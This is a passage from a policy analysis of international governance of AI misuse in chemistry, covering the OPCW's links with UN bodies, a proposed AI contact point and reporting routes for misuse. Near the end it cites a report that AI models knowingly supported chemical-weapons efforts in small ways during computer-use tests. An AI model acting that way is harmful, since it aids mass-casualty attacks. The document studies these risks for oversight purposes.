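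Sponsorship reduces part of the burden. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the European Union paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the August session. This lets scientists take part for a week but does not give their governments staff to follow the subject for the rest of the year. AI could also help with the paperwork. The OPCW's working group used a language model to combine its members' contributions into drafts, which people then checked. A small delegation could similarly use one to compare versions of a text, although it would still need someone to negotiate.

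Countries seem to take part unevenly in AI governance. In 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the UN's advisory body on AI, examined seven prominent AI initiatives and found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 were party to none. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* gives the total as 193 UN member states, which leaves 68 that were party to some but not all.

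| Participation in the seven initiatives | Countries | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 7 | 4% |
| Some | 68 | 35% |
| None | 118 | 61% |

The count is correct, but it depends heavily on which initiatives were included. One was a statement by G7 ministers, so at most seven countries could have been party to all of them. The advisory body also left out UN initiatives, including UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which 193 member states adopted. If it had included that recommendation, very few countries would have been party to none. The count is good evidence that most governments had no place in the smaller groups that shaped AI policy, but not that they had no say on AI anywhere.

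It is also out of date as a measure of access. According to Brookings, the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 was the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together. Access to chemical weapons diplomacy has always been more equal. Only four UN members are outside the OPCW, so at least 114 of the 118 countries in the "none" group already have a vote there. For them, the OPCW may be a better place to influence policy on AI and chemistry than any of the seven initiatives.

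### Forum shopping

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, describe several forms of forum shopping. A government can move an issue to another forum, leave an organisation, create a new one or play several off against each other. It might do this to gain influence, or to satisfy voters by sending an issue to a body too weak to act.

Powerful countries have most often succeeded at this. Cihon and colleagues give the example of intellectual property, which developing countries wanted to discuss in the UN's trade and development body. Developed countries pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), despite the developing countries' protests.

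It would be good evidence of forum shopping if a government moved a proposal to another forum after losing in the first, or told each forum that the matter belonged to another. There is no clear public case of this on AI and chemical weapons. Some delegates at the biological weapons talks have wondered about using a different forum, but they were not speaking for their delegations. A week before the August session, Iranian and Russian ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the Biological Weapons Convention. This could help them coordinate their objections, but it is not evidence that they are moving an issue from one forum to another.

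The UN's Panel and Dialogue exclude military matters, so a government could avoid a question about chemical weapons there by calling it military. It could then tell a military forum that chemistry software was a civilian product. Companies can also choose among forums. Cihon and colleagues noted that leading technology companies had joined an OECD expert group on AI but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority.

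Forum shopping can help as well as harm. After Russia's 2017 veto ended the joint inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, other governments took the matter to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018, the States Parties voted by 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify those responsible for such attacks. Without a second forum, the veto would probably have ended international efforts to identify them. Russia regarded the new mandate as an improper expansion of the OPCW's role, while supporters thought it restored an essential function.

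### The case for and against a central body

A central body for AI governance might reduce some of these problems. Cihon and colleagues examined the idea using the history of trade, environmental and security agreements, and developed it further in *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020). They define centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues, and compare its general advantages and disadvantages without choosing a particular design.

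One advantage of a central institution is political power. The WTO became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Where no institution has such authority, policies can conflict. For example, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons as replacement chemicals, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments later had to amend the treaty to deal with them.

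Similarly, one forum might encourage poorer countries to use automated laboratories while another asked the laboratories' operators to restrict access. The UN Panel has described the benefits of these laboratories and the OPCW's group has warned about misuse, but neither has given instructions that contradict the other's. A central body could resolve such a conflict, though governments would have to agree to give it powers over software developers that the OPCW does not have. If the OPCW's main purpose were to spread AI's benefits, it might also become reluctant to ask for stricter controls on chemistry tools.

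Centralisation could also save money and make participation easier. Separate bodies compete for scarce machine learning experts, and governments pay for travel and reporting to each one. This argument is strong for general monitoring of AI, which a shared team could do for several treaties. The OPCW's group acknowledged that many important advances come from outside chemistry, which makes them hard for an organisation of chemical weapons specialists to follow. Centralisation would save less on chemical expertise, because the central body would still need toxicologists, chemists and people who know how weapons programmes operate.

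The main argument against a central body is that it could take too long to create. Governments spent three years negotiating the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and another eight bringing it into force. In trade, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, and a later round with 125 participants took 91 months. Cihon and colleagues expected AI to be especially difficult because a few countries and companies have most of the technology and expertise.

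The chemical and biological forums show that a body's speed depends heavily on what governments ask it to do. By the start of its August 2026 session, the Biological Weapons Convention's working group had used 52 of its 62 working days and still had no agreed report. The UN's Scientific Panel, which also serves every member state, published its first report less than a year after the General Assembly approved its terms of reference. The Panel only gives advice, whereas the working group must agree by consensus on new institutions and obligations. A central body that gathered evidence could probably start quickly, but one that regulated chemistry software would take much longer.

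Centralised institutions can also adapt poorly. LawAI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* describes a book by Maas, which argues that many approaches to AI governance will be too static unless they can respond to changes in technology, law and politics. A centralised institution can do more damage when it fails, and its failure could discredit later, better proposals. A single body gives lobbyists one target, although wealthy companies and powerful states can also afford to send people to every meeting of a fragmented system.

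Cihon and colleagues suggested scheduled renegotiation and expiry dates as ways to keep an institution up to date. The Chemical Weapons Convention is already reviewed every five years, but governments failed to agree at the last two reviews.

Wide membership can also be hard to combine with strict rules. Cihon and colleagues argue that negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without Senate approval. Strict limits on AI could likewise drive away the countries that lead its development. The chemical weapons ban does combine nearly universal membership with inspections, but many countries lack national laws to implement it, so even strict rules can be carried out unevenly.

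Cihon and colleagues left open whether centralisation was right or wrong. They argued that a well-designed institution could help, but that a bad one that was hard for governments to change might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also warned that the real problem might be geopolitical. This is a serious objection in the chemical case, because the governments that disagree in The Hague about Syria and Russia would bring the same disputes to a new body.

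More recent analyses are also cautious. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls efforts to consolidate AI governance premature and favours the existing decentralised system. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers some fragmentation inevitable. An earlier article, *Mapping global AI governance*, reported the first signs of consolidation around the OECD, but the UN has since created its own Panel and Dialogue.

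In the meantime, Cihon and colleagues wanted someone to monitor whether AI bodies contradict one another, whether they cooperate, and whether they fill gaps on their own initiative. They suggested surveys of officials and computer analysis of documents, with regular reviews by the OECD or a UN coordination board. On chemical weapons, the bodies show little sign of contradicting one another so far. Cooperation is weak, as the Panel's silence on the OPCW suggests. The record on gaps is mixed, because the OPCW responded to AI without being told to, but nobody has taken charge of standards for remote laboratories.

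### What separate forums contribute

Separate forums can develop specialist knowledge that a general AI body would find hard to reproduce. OPCW staff know how chemical plants work and what a suspicious purchase looks like, while AI developers and institutes know how people get around a model's safeguards. Someone planning an attack might leave traces in both areas, and neither group would reliably recognise those outside its own. The two groups need to exchange information, but they do not need to work for the same organisation.

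Specialists in different fields also make different assumptions, so they can catch each other's mistakes. An AI expert may be impressed by a model's answer to a chemistry question, while a chemist notices that the proposed method would not work. A chemist may underestimate how quickly models will improve. These benefits depend on each group reading the other's work, because mistakes go uncorrected when the groups are isolated.

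Several forums also let governments try different approaches at the same time. The European Union has binding rules for the largest models, the G7 relies on voluntary reports from companies, and the OPCW's group has proposed partnerships between countries with different levels of AI expertise. Cihon and colleagues cite research on "polycentric" governance, in which many centres make decisions and learn from one another. This research suggests that varied approaches can be more creative than a single central policy, and that some can begin to work before every country agrees.

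The InterAcademy Partnership's trial in Trieste was an experiment of this kind, letting scientists practise giving advice on AI without waiting for governments to create a formal body. Successful ideas can also spread between treaties. At the August 2026 talks, India proposed a text on international cooperation that used wording from the Chemical Weapons Convention and from earlier biological weapons conferences, CBW Events reported. Delegates still argued about the text, but they did not have to start from scratch.

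Trying different policies in separate forums is useful only if someone compares the results. The European Union, the G7 and the OPCW have different members and aims, and no forum currently assesses which of their approaches does most to prevent chemical misuse. Without such a comparison, governments could continue with several weak policies and justify them as experiments.

Separate forums also let some work continue when one forum is blocked. Negotiations on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, but the OPCW continued to inspect chemical facilities because it had its own treaty, staff and budget. If the biological working group fails in December 2026, the OPCW can likewise go on studying AI. Its members would keep all their powers, though they would lose a potential partner.

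This protection has limits, because one forum can take over another's advice and discussion fairly easily, but not its verification or model testing. If the OPCW ran short of money for inspections, no AI institute would have the right to enter a chemical plant in its place. If a government closed its AI institute, the OPCW would have neither the staff nor the access to test the latest models.

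## Liaison arrangements between the bodies

A liaison arrangement is a standing channel between two bodies, such as a legal agreement, a named official, a seat at meetings, a shared expert or a regular joint event. The OPCW's AI working group wanted closer relationships with other organisations but did not choose among these arrangements. A workshop takes a few months to arrange but is unsuitable for sharing confidential documents, while an agreement that covers such documents can take years.

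| Kind of link | Who authorises it | What can pass through it | What it costs | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal agreement | Member states on both sides | Official reports, agenda items, referrals and some confidential material | Years of negotiation, then little | Nobody uses it, or governments block the next step |
| Contact point or observer seat | Heads of the two secretariats, or the members of the host body | Plans, drafts, questions and early warnings | Part or all of a salary, and travel | The official leaves or has no influence |
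| Shared experts | Whoever appoints the experts, often a Director-General | Knowledge and informal judgement | Travel and the experts' time | The knowledge stays with the individuals |
| Joint activities | The secretariats, within their existing programmes | Public information and training | Travel and a venue | Contact stops when the event or the money ends |

### The UN-OPCW relationship agreement

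The OPCW has its own treaty, members and budget, and is not a UN agency. A legal agreement that the two organisations signed on 17 October 2000 governs its dealings with the UN. The text appears in the UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2001). Under the agreement, the UN recognises the OPCW as independent and as the organisation responsible for the chemical weapons ban, and both sides promise to consult each other and avoid unnecessary duplication.

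The agreement took more than four years to complete. The General Assembly asked for one in May 1997, less than a month after the Convention entered into force, and gave its final approval in September 2001. This was partly because the Executive Council can conclude agreements with states and international organisations only if the Conference of the States Parties approves them first. This agreement was the first the OPCW concluded under that rule. The Council avoided some of the delay by authorising the Director-General to sign before the final approvals, so both organisations could apply the text provisionally.

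The OPCW Director-General keeps the UN informed of routine work and reports regularly to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Each organisation can propose items for the other's agenda, circulate written statements to the other's members and attend many of the other's meetings without a vote. If the General Assembly or the Security Council requests information, the OPCW has to provide it within the limits of its competence and the Convention. Otherwise, neither organisation has to hand over material that its own confidentiality rules protect.

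The agreement covers "any matter that may relate to the object and purpose of the Convention", which is broad enough to include AI, although the agreement does not mention it. The OPCW could therefore propose that the General Assembly discuss AI and toxic chemicals. The Secretary-General and the Director-General can also make supplementary arrangements themselves, including for staff exchanges. A short arrangement on AI would be much quicker than a new agreement, though the two organisations would still have to decide who pays for the work.

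The agreement is less useful for reaching the newer AI bodies. The Director-General may attend the General Assembly's committees and, where appropriate, its subsidiary organs, but the Scientific Panel consists of individual experts and has no seats for organisations. The OECD, the European Union's AI Office, national AI institutes and AI companies are outside the UN, so the OPCW needs separate channels to them.

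Under Article VIII of the Convention, the Executive Council can bring a case of "particular gravity and urgency" directly to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Article XII gives the Conference a similar power for grave cases. Under the relationship agreement, both kinds of referral go through the Secretary-General and include the relevant information and conclusions.

These powers would suit a case in which a government appeared to be using AI to develop a chemical weapon, but not a general warning that models are becoming more capable, because there would be no particular case to refer. A referral also needs the support of member states. If the Council cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of its members, or 28 of the 41, must approve any decision of substance. Even after a referral, the Security Council might do nothing, as its record on Syria shows.

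### What happened in Syria

The relationship agreement had its first serious test in 2013. On 20 March, the Syrian government asked the UN to investigate an alleged chemical attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. Syria had not yet joined the Convention, so the OPCW could not send inspectors on its own authority. In the 1980s, the General Assembly had given the Secretary-General the power to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks, but he had no inspectors of his own.

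The relationship agreement requires the OPCW to cooperate closely with the Secretary-General when chemical weapons are allegedly used in a case involving a state outside the Convention, as Syria then was. If he asks, the OPCW must also put its resources at his disposal. The OPCW and the UN had worked out the practical details in a supplementary arrangement in 2012, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had signed its own memorandum with the UN in 2011. Within about a week of Syria's request, the Secretary-General announced an investigation and chose Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist, to lead it. The OPCW provided inspectors and access to its designated laboratories, and the WHO provided medical specialists.

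The team then waited almost five months to start work in Syria. France and the United Kingdom had reported other alleged attacks, and the Syrian government did not want the inspectors to investigate them all. The team reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, a much larger attack killed many people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of the capital. The inspectors were already nearby and interviewed survivors and collected samples between 26 and 29 August. On 16 September, 26 days after the attack, the UN published their finding that rockets had delivered the nerve agent sarin.

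The advance arrangements established who would supply the people, equipment and laboratories, but they could not make a government let investigators into its territory. A similar arrangement for AI could settle in advance who would examine a suspicious model or a laboratory's records, though investigators would still need the consent of the company or country that held them.

The 2013 team had no mandate to say who was responsible. In August 2015, the Security Council unanimously created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to do so. If an OPCW fact-finding mission found that an attack had probably taken place, the joint body tried to identify those behind it. A three-person panel led the work, with staff who had political, legal and technical skills.

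The joint body held the Syrian government responsible for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It attributed two sulfur mustard attacks to the Islamic State group. Russia rejected the findings against Syria and criticised the investigators' methods, including their failure to visit Khan Shaykhun. Between 24 October and 17 November 2017, Russia vetoed three draft resolutions that would have extended the mandate, and the body closed.

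The relationship agreement and the OPCW's fact-finding mission both survived. The Joint Investigative Mechanism was more vulnerable because the Security Council had to renew its mandate, and its findings, though valuable, made renewal less likely. The OPCW's later mandate to identify attackers does not depend on the Security Council.

This is a reason to base routine contact about AI on the powers the two secretariats already have. Governments could negotiate a special mandate for investigations separately. If they refused to renew it, officials could still exchange information about new models, just as the UN and the OPCW kept exchanging information about Syria through monthly reports.

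### Contact points and seats at meetings

A contact point is an official whom another organisation can approach with questions. An observer seat lets an organisation attend meetings and usually speak, but not vote. Both are easier to arrange than a legal agreement. They are most useful while plans are still changing, because comments can still influence a draft.

In 2018, the UN Secretary-General and the heads of other organisations agreed the Global Counter-Terrorism Coordination Compact, which now connects more than 40 bodies, including some outside the UN, such as the OPCW, INTERPOL and the World Customs Organization. Members of the Compact, which is not a treaty, exchange plans and run projects through working groups, including one on emerging threats. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism provides the secretariat.

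Membership of the Compact mainly takes up OPCW staff time, although projects need money from donors. The Compact would be a reasonable place to discuss terrorists' use of AI in chemistry, because police and customs organisations already take part, but it is a poor place to discuss state weapons programmes. Because it has so many members and threats to cover, the main danger is that a specialised subject gets a few minutes at a meeting and nobody has to follow it up.

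The UN also had an inter-agency group on AI, in which officials from across the UN system exchanged information. The UN CEB's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)* describes how a committee of the CEB, the board that brings together the heads of UN organisations, created the group in October 2020. The International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO led the group, which wrote principles for the UN's own use of AI and helped to build a catalogue of more than 700 AI initiatives. The committee ended the group's mandate in 2025 because it had always meant the group to be temporary.

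The group continued in another form. According to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, it has become a stable coordination mechanism with more than 50 UN member entities and a secretariat run by ITU and UNESCO. Its role has also grown, because the General Assembly resolution that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue asked the Secretary-General to draw on the group's capacities to support both. A seat in the group could bring the OPCW closer to the people who prepare the Panel's work.

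The OPCW does not appear to be a member of the group. ITU's page describes the members as UN entities but gives no full list, so the best evidence is indirect. ITU publishes an annual survey of what UN bodies are doing with AI. The 2024 edition, *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, has 53 chapters, including one on the UN staff pension fund, but none on the OPCW, even though the OPCW held its Rabat conference on AI that year. The OPCW is also not among the contributors to the 2023 edition. This is not proof, because an organisation could attend the group without contributing to the survey.

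The OPCW's legal status is probably not what keeps it from having a chapter in the 2024 survey. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors the world for nuclear explosions and is also independent of the UN, has a chapter, as does the International Atomic Energy Agency. The OPCW could reasonably ask ITU and UNESCO for one. In the meantime, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNIDIR and UNICRI all contribute to the survey and could raise chemical weapons there, but none of them can speak for the OPCW.

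### Experts who work with both sides

Scientists have linked the chemical and biological treaties more successfully than diplomats have. In 2011, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board set up a temporary working group on the convergence of chemistry and biology. Chemists were learning to make complex biological molecules, and biologists were engineering organisms to produce chemicals. The group examined what this meant for the chemical treaty, whose inspection system assumed conventional chemical plants. In its final report in June 2014, the group recommended closer contact with experts on the biological side.

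A few months later, the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, held its first Spiez Convergence workshop. The workshops bring together academic scientists, people from industry and officials who work on the two treaties, and the organisers publish a report after each one. Switzerland pays most of the cost. No treaty conference had to approve the series, so the organisers can invite anyone who can contribute usefully.

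The best evidence that this arrangement works is a 2021 talk by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company that tested its own software to prepare for it. A meeting of treaty diplomats would probably not have invited the company.

The workshop could not make anyone act on the result, and the OPCW's AI working group did not start until more than three years after the talk. The delay had other causes, including how long AI took to become a political priority, but a contact at the OPCW responsible for following up such findings might have shortened it.

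Experts can also sit on more than one body. For example, a chemist on the OPCW's Board could join a temporary group under the proposed biological science mechanism and tell each group what the other was planning to study. This would cost little beyond travel. But these experts usually serve in a personal capacity, so they cannot make promises for an organisation or pass on its confidential papers.

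Board members also leave. Four new members joined in January 2025 and seven were due to leave at the end of that year, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025). The Board could therefore have lost more than a quarter of its personal connections at once. A fairly simple remedy is for someone on the permanent staff to know who the useful contacts are and keep in touch with them.

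The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024) recommended that the Secretariat hire experts in fields such as AI and synthetic biology, or borrow them from other organisations for short periods. A year later, the Board again recommended recruiting people with knowledge of emerging technologies.

Borrowing an expert on secondment is quicker than creating a post and can bring in someone who has worked at an AI institute. But it creates a conflict of interest if the lender is a company whose products the OPCW might criticise. A government institute would be a safer lender, though some States Parties might object if every seconded expert came from the same few countries.

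### Joint briefings and training

Disarmament agencies already discuss AI together. On 25 October 2024, the day after the Rabat conference ended, representatives of five organisations appeared at a side event of the General Assembly's First Committee. C4ISRNET's *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024) reports that the OPCW's Hong Li warned that large language models could help terrorists or states find instructions for making chemical weapons. Officials from the International Atomic Energy Agency and the CTBTO described how they used machine learning to review surveillance video and detect nuclear tests.

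An event like this costs little because many of the participants are in New York anyway, and it can reach First Committee delegates who rarely deal with chemical weapons. However, everything the speakers say is public, and there is no report that the five organisations agreed to do anything together afterwards. They could get more from the event by meeting privately the next morning to compare their plans for the coming year.

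From 26 to 29 May 2026, the OPCW and the Biological Weapons Convention's Implementation Support Unit held a workshop on policy and diplomacy for scientists at the OPCW's technology centre in the Netherlands. Although the two bodies had worked in parallel for almost 20 years, this was the first event they had organised jointly, according to the OPCW's *Contribution to the Report of the Secretary-General to the 81st Session*.

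In its *Invitation to Apply for a Workshop on Policy and Diplomacy for Scientists* (2026), the OPCW offered to sponsor up to 13 participants and the support unit 12, with each body choosing its own. The OPCW's applicants had to come from developing countries or economies in transition, be under 45 and have earned a doctorate in the previous ten years. The programme covered both treaties, the convergence of chemistry and biology, ethics, and the challenges that AI and other new technologies pose for industry.

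This was a sensible place to start, because neither secretariat needed new powers from its members and the costs were mostly flights, insurance and daily allowances. But AI was only part of one of the seven topics, and the participants were young scientists rather than the people who monitor AI for either treaty. The benefits may come years later, if some participants become government advisers. The BWC Implementation Support Unit listed what participants should be able to explain by the end, such as how advances in science affect the two treaties. A second workshop could add a closed day on AI for staff and advisers.

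The OPCW also works regularly with UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute. In April 2026, four UNICRI experts helped train 24 OPCW staff in forensics and crime scene management. The two organisations have also run EU-funded regional workshops on applying the Convention. UNICRI reports that one in Manila brought together police, prosecutors, customs officers and other officials from 13 Asian countries. UNICRI already works on AI, so the two organisations could add a session on AI misuse to these courses without creating a new programme.

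The OPCW's AI events have connected it mainly with governments. After Rabat, it held a workshop in Shanghai with China in June 2025 and another in Seoul in April 2026 on AI in the chemical industry. In its account of the three events, the OPCW names no international AI body as a co-organiser. Inviting one would be an easy way to improve the next event.

Exercises may be better than lectures at showing where bodies lack a link. In November 2023, the OPCW's working group on terrorism took 48 people from 24 States Parties through an imaginary chemical attack, from the preparations to the investigation. Participants practised coordination between agencies and asked for more regular exchanges with the Scientific Advisory Board. A similar exercise could begin with an AI company noticing suspicious requests, which would quickly show whether any participant knew whom the company should call.

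### The Rio conventions' Joint Liaison Group

Environmental treaties have a longer record of liaison. The UN conventions on climate change, biodiversity and desertification all grew out of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and their subjects overlap. A new forest, for example, can store carbon and protect soil but destroy the habitat of animals that need open land. In 2001, the three secretariats set up a Joint Liaison Group to exchange information and coordinate their work.

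The group consists of the heads of the three conventions' secretariats, with their staff and officers of the conventions' scientific bodies. It has no power over the conventions' decisions. It has helped produce shared calendars, publications on subjects such as forests and adaptation to climate change, and a joint pavilion at the conventions' conferences, which are useful but mostly provide information and publicity.

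There is much less evidence that the group has changed what governments decide. In 2024, 23 years after the group was formed, the parties to the biodiversity convention were still inviting views on whether the three treaties should have a joint work programme. The secretariats could not create one themselves because each answers to its own conference. The treaties also have different members. The United States, for example, has joined the desertification convention but not the biodiversity convention.

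A chemical and biological version would have the same weakness, and it would also be lopsided because the OPCW has several hundred staff and the biological treaty's support unit has only a handful. Frequent formal meetings would take up much of the smaller office's time. The example of the Rio conventions suggests giving a liaison officer a few specific tasks with results that governments can check, instead of a general instruction to promote cooperation.

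### A design for an AI contact point at the OPCW

The most practical first step would be to appoint one full-time AI contact point in the Technical Secretariat. The design proposed here is not an OPCW plan. The Director-General could create the role by written instruction, citing the working group's third recommendation and the Scientific Advisory Board's two requests for staff. The official would work beside the Board's secretary. A named deputy would cover absences and provide continuity when the official leaves, since the OPCW generally limits how long its staff can serve.

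The mandate should fit on one page. The official would follow what other bodies are doing on AI and toxic chemicals, tell them what the OPCW knows, arrange expert help between the OPCW and those bodies, and warn the Director-General about duplication or gaps. The official would not investigate people, judge whether a company's model was safe or negotiate for the States Parties. If a message concerned a suspected crime, the official would direct the sender to the responsible national authorities.

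Six counterparts would be enough to begin with.

| Counterpart | What the OPCW would ask for | What it could offer |
|---|---|---|
| UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Early notice of the Scientific Panel's work on misuse | Chemists to review drafts |
| ITU and UNESCO | A seat in the inter-agency group on AI | Its AI study and training materials |
| Biological Weapons Convention support unit | Plans for studies of AI and toxins | Shared briefings on general AI trends |
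| International network of AI institutes | A list of the chemical subjects that tests cover, without the questions | Advice on which subjects matter to the Convention |
| European Union's AI Office | General lessons from companies' risk assessments | Help in interpreting chemical risks |
| UNICRI | Experience from police and prosecutors | Chemical expertise for courses on AI and crime |

ITU and UNESCO would be especially efficient contacts because one relationship could give the OPCW access to both the inter-agency group and the UN's Global Dialogue. They run the group, and they also coordinate the Dialogue, as an invitation in ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) explains. Companies are deliberately absent from the list. The Frontier Model Forum could join it after the first year, once the OPCW has agreed rules on commercial secrets and conflicts of interest.

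A full-time official has roughly 220 working days a year after holidays and training. The plan below uses all of them.

| Yearly task | Days |
|---|---|
| Monthly calls with each counterpart, at half a day per call with preparation and notes | 36 |
| Four short briefings for the Director-General, which the Secretariat could also share with States Parties | 40 |
| Meetings elsewhere, such as the First Committee, the Global Dialogue and the biological weapons talks | 30 |
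| One joint workshop or exercise | 35 |
| An annual comparison of the bodies' plans, to find duplication and gaps | 25 |
| Questions from States Parties and national authorities | 30 |
| Time for urgent requests | 24 |
| Total | 220 |

The official should exchange public or unrestricted material wherever possible. A summary such as "testers found that safeguards worked less well in some languages" would be useful to the OPCW without the prompts or chemical details behind it. If a counterpart had to send something more sensitive, the two sides would first agree who could read it and whether the OPCW could pass it to States Parties. Some governments will want assurance that the official does not share more with one country's AI institute than with the States Parties, so the Director-General should publish a list of counterparts and meetings each year.

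The arrangement might cost about €300,000 a year. This assumes €180,000 for an experienced professional in The Hague, including pension, insurance and allowances, and €40,000 for a half-time assistant. Another €25,000 might go to travel, €40,000 to the joint event, and €15,000 to secure communications and other expenses. These planning figures could be wrong by a quarter or more, but the total would still be well under one per cent of the OPCW's annual budget. For comparison, the OPCW offered up to €65,000 to each of four teams in its AI Research Challenge, or up to €260,000 altogether.

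Voluntary contributions or a secondment could pay for a trial in 2027 and 2028. A permanent post would need money from the regular budget, which the States Parties would have to approve. They could consider it in late 2028, after the review conference. Starting with a trial makes sense because the role is easy to end if it fails.

The most likely failure is that the official does little more than organise meetings. Counterparts might reply politely but keep planning without the OPCW, or the Secretariat might give the official unrelated work whenever another office was short of staff. The Director-General should decide at the start what would count as success. By the end of 2028, the OPCW should have a seat in the inter-agency group or a written reason for its exclusion. Chemists should have reviewed at least one relevant text from the Scientific Panel, and the network of AI institutes should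 have disclosed which chemical subjects its members test. At least one body should have changed or dropped a planned study because another was already doing the work. If none of this had happened after two years, the States Parties would have little reason to make the post permanent.

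## Shared reporting on AI misuse in chemistry

An AI contact point at the OPCW could act only on information that others sent it. AI companies hold much of the evidence of misuse, because they see their own test results and their customers' requests before any government does. Shared reporting means gathering this information once, in a common form, and passing it to each body that needs it. No established system does this for AI and chemical weapons, but existing laws and treaties cover parts of the process by which a company's information could reach the OPCW.

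### An invented case

A Californian company is about to sell a large general-purpose model in the European Union. Its testers find that the model gives more help with making toxic chemicals than the company's previous one, so the company adds safeguards before the release. Two months later, the safeguards block a customer who keeps asking for that kind of help, and the company closes the account. The customer got access through a reseller and appears to be in a country that belongs to the OPCW but has no AI law.

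The table follows the information step by step. A duty is something required by a law or by a commitment made under it. A choice is something the company or authority may do, and a gap is a step with no rule or procedure.

| Step | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company tells the EU's AI Office about the test finding | Duty for companies that signed the EU code | The code requires a report on each new model |
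| The company publishes the results of its risk assessment | Duty | Californian law requires this before release |
| The company tells a national AI institute | Choice | The institutes rely on voluntary agreements |
| The company reports the blocked customer to the AI Office or to California | Choice | Nobody came to harm |
| The company tells the police | Usually a choice | A duty may arise if lives are in immediate danger |
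| California informs the US government | Choice | The law allows it |
| The AI Office informs a national authority under the Convention | Gap | No procedure connects them |
| A national authority informs the OPCW | Choice | The Convention has no reporting duty for AI misuse |
| The OPCW warns other States Parties | Gap | States have not agreed how it should do so |

The test finding would reach regulators fairly reliably. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, explains what companies should send under Article 55 of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A company normally gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report includes all relevant test results, a description of the safeguards and at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant test. The company can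 remove passages only if national security law requires it, which could easily happen with American tests on chemical weapons.

California law would make some of the same information public. Before releasing a new model, developers of the largest models must publish a report that includes the results of risk assessments, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks every quarter, on a schedule described in the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The California Legislature made these summaries confidential and limited them to risks from a company's internal use of its models. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so help with a smaller chemical attack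 might not count.

A real finding already comes close to the invented one. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found two of its models more open to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer, and that the models had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons in small ways. Anthropic published the result, so OPCW staff could read about it in the news. But no one in particular is asked to respond to a public report, and a busy official could easily miss it.

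### Why a blocked customer may go unreported

The EU code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm done. A company has 10 days to report a death in which its model played a part and 15 days to report serious damage to someone's health. Neither deadline applies to our invented customer, who received no help and hurt nobody. The code mentions near misses mainly as background in a report on an actual incident, or as a reason to update the Model Report if they undermine the company's case that the model is safe. Our example wouldn't call for an update on those grounds, because a safeguard that worked would strengthen the company's case.

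Californian law has a similar limit. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists a catastrophic risk that materialises, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, among the incidents that developers must report within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The company in the example could argue that a failed request was not an incident. The company or a member of the public could still report the customer voluntarily.

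Reporting only the incidents that cause harm would miss useful warnings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed itself. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rated the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Other companies could learn from this mistake whether or not anyone exploited it.

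The company could also report to the police. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life, but it is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. The company would have to decide which country's police to contact, because the reseller has hidden the customer's location.

### From the regulators to The Hague

California's statute, in the copy published by Counsel Stack, allows the state to pass incident reports to its legislature, governor and agencies, and to the federal government. The US State Department is the national authority under the Convention, so a report could lawfully reach the OPCW. For that to happen, officials in California, the officials who receive the report in Washington, and those who deal with the OPCW would each have to choose to pass it on.

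The European route is less clear. Under the code, incident reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to "national competent authorities", which are AI regulators, not the national authorities that apply the Chemical Weapons Convention. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements, but the OPCW is not a foreign regulator. The European Union is not a State Party to the Convention, although all its members are. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office to "engage much more actively in international fora", and a procedure for chemical cases would be a good first step.

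National AI institutes could be a shortcut, because they already discuss dangerous capabilities with companies. An institute might pass the test finding to the officials in its government who handle the Convention. It is less likely to hear about the customer, since its agreements with companies cover models, not individual users.

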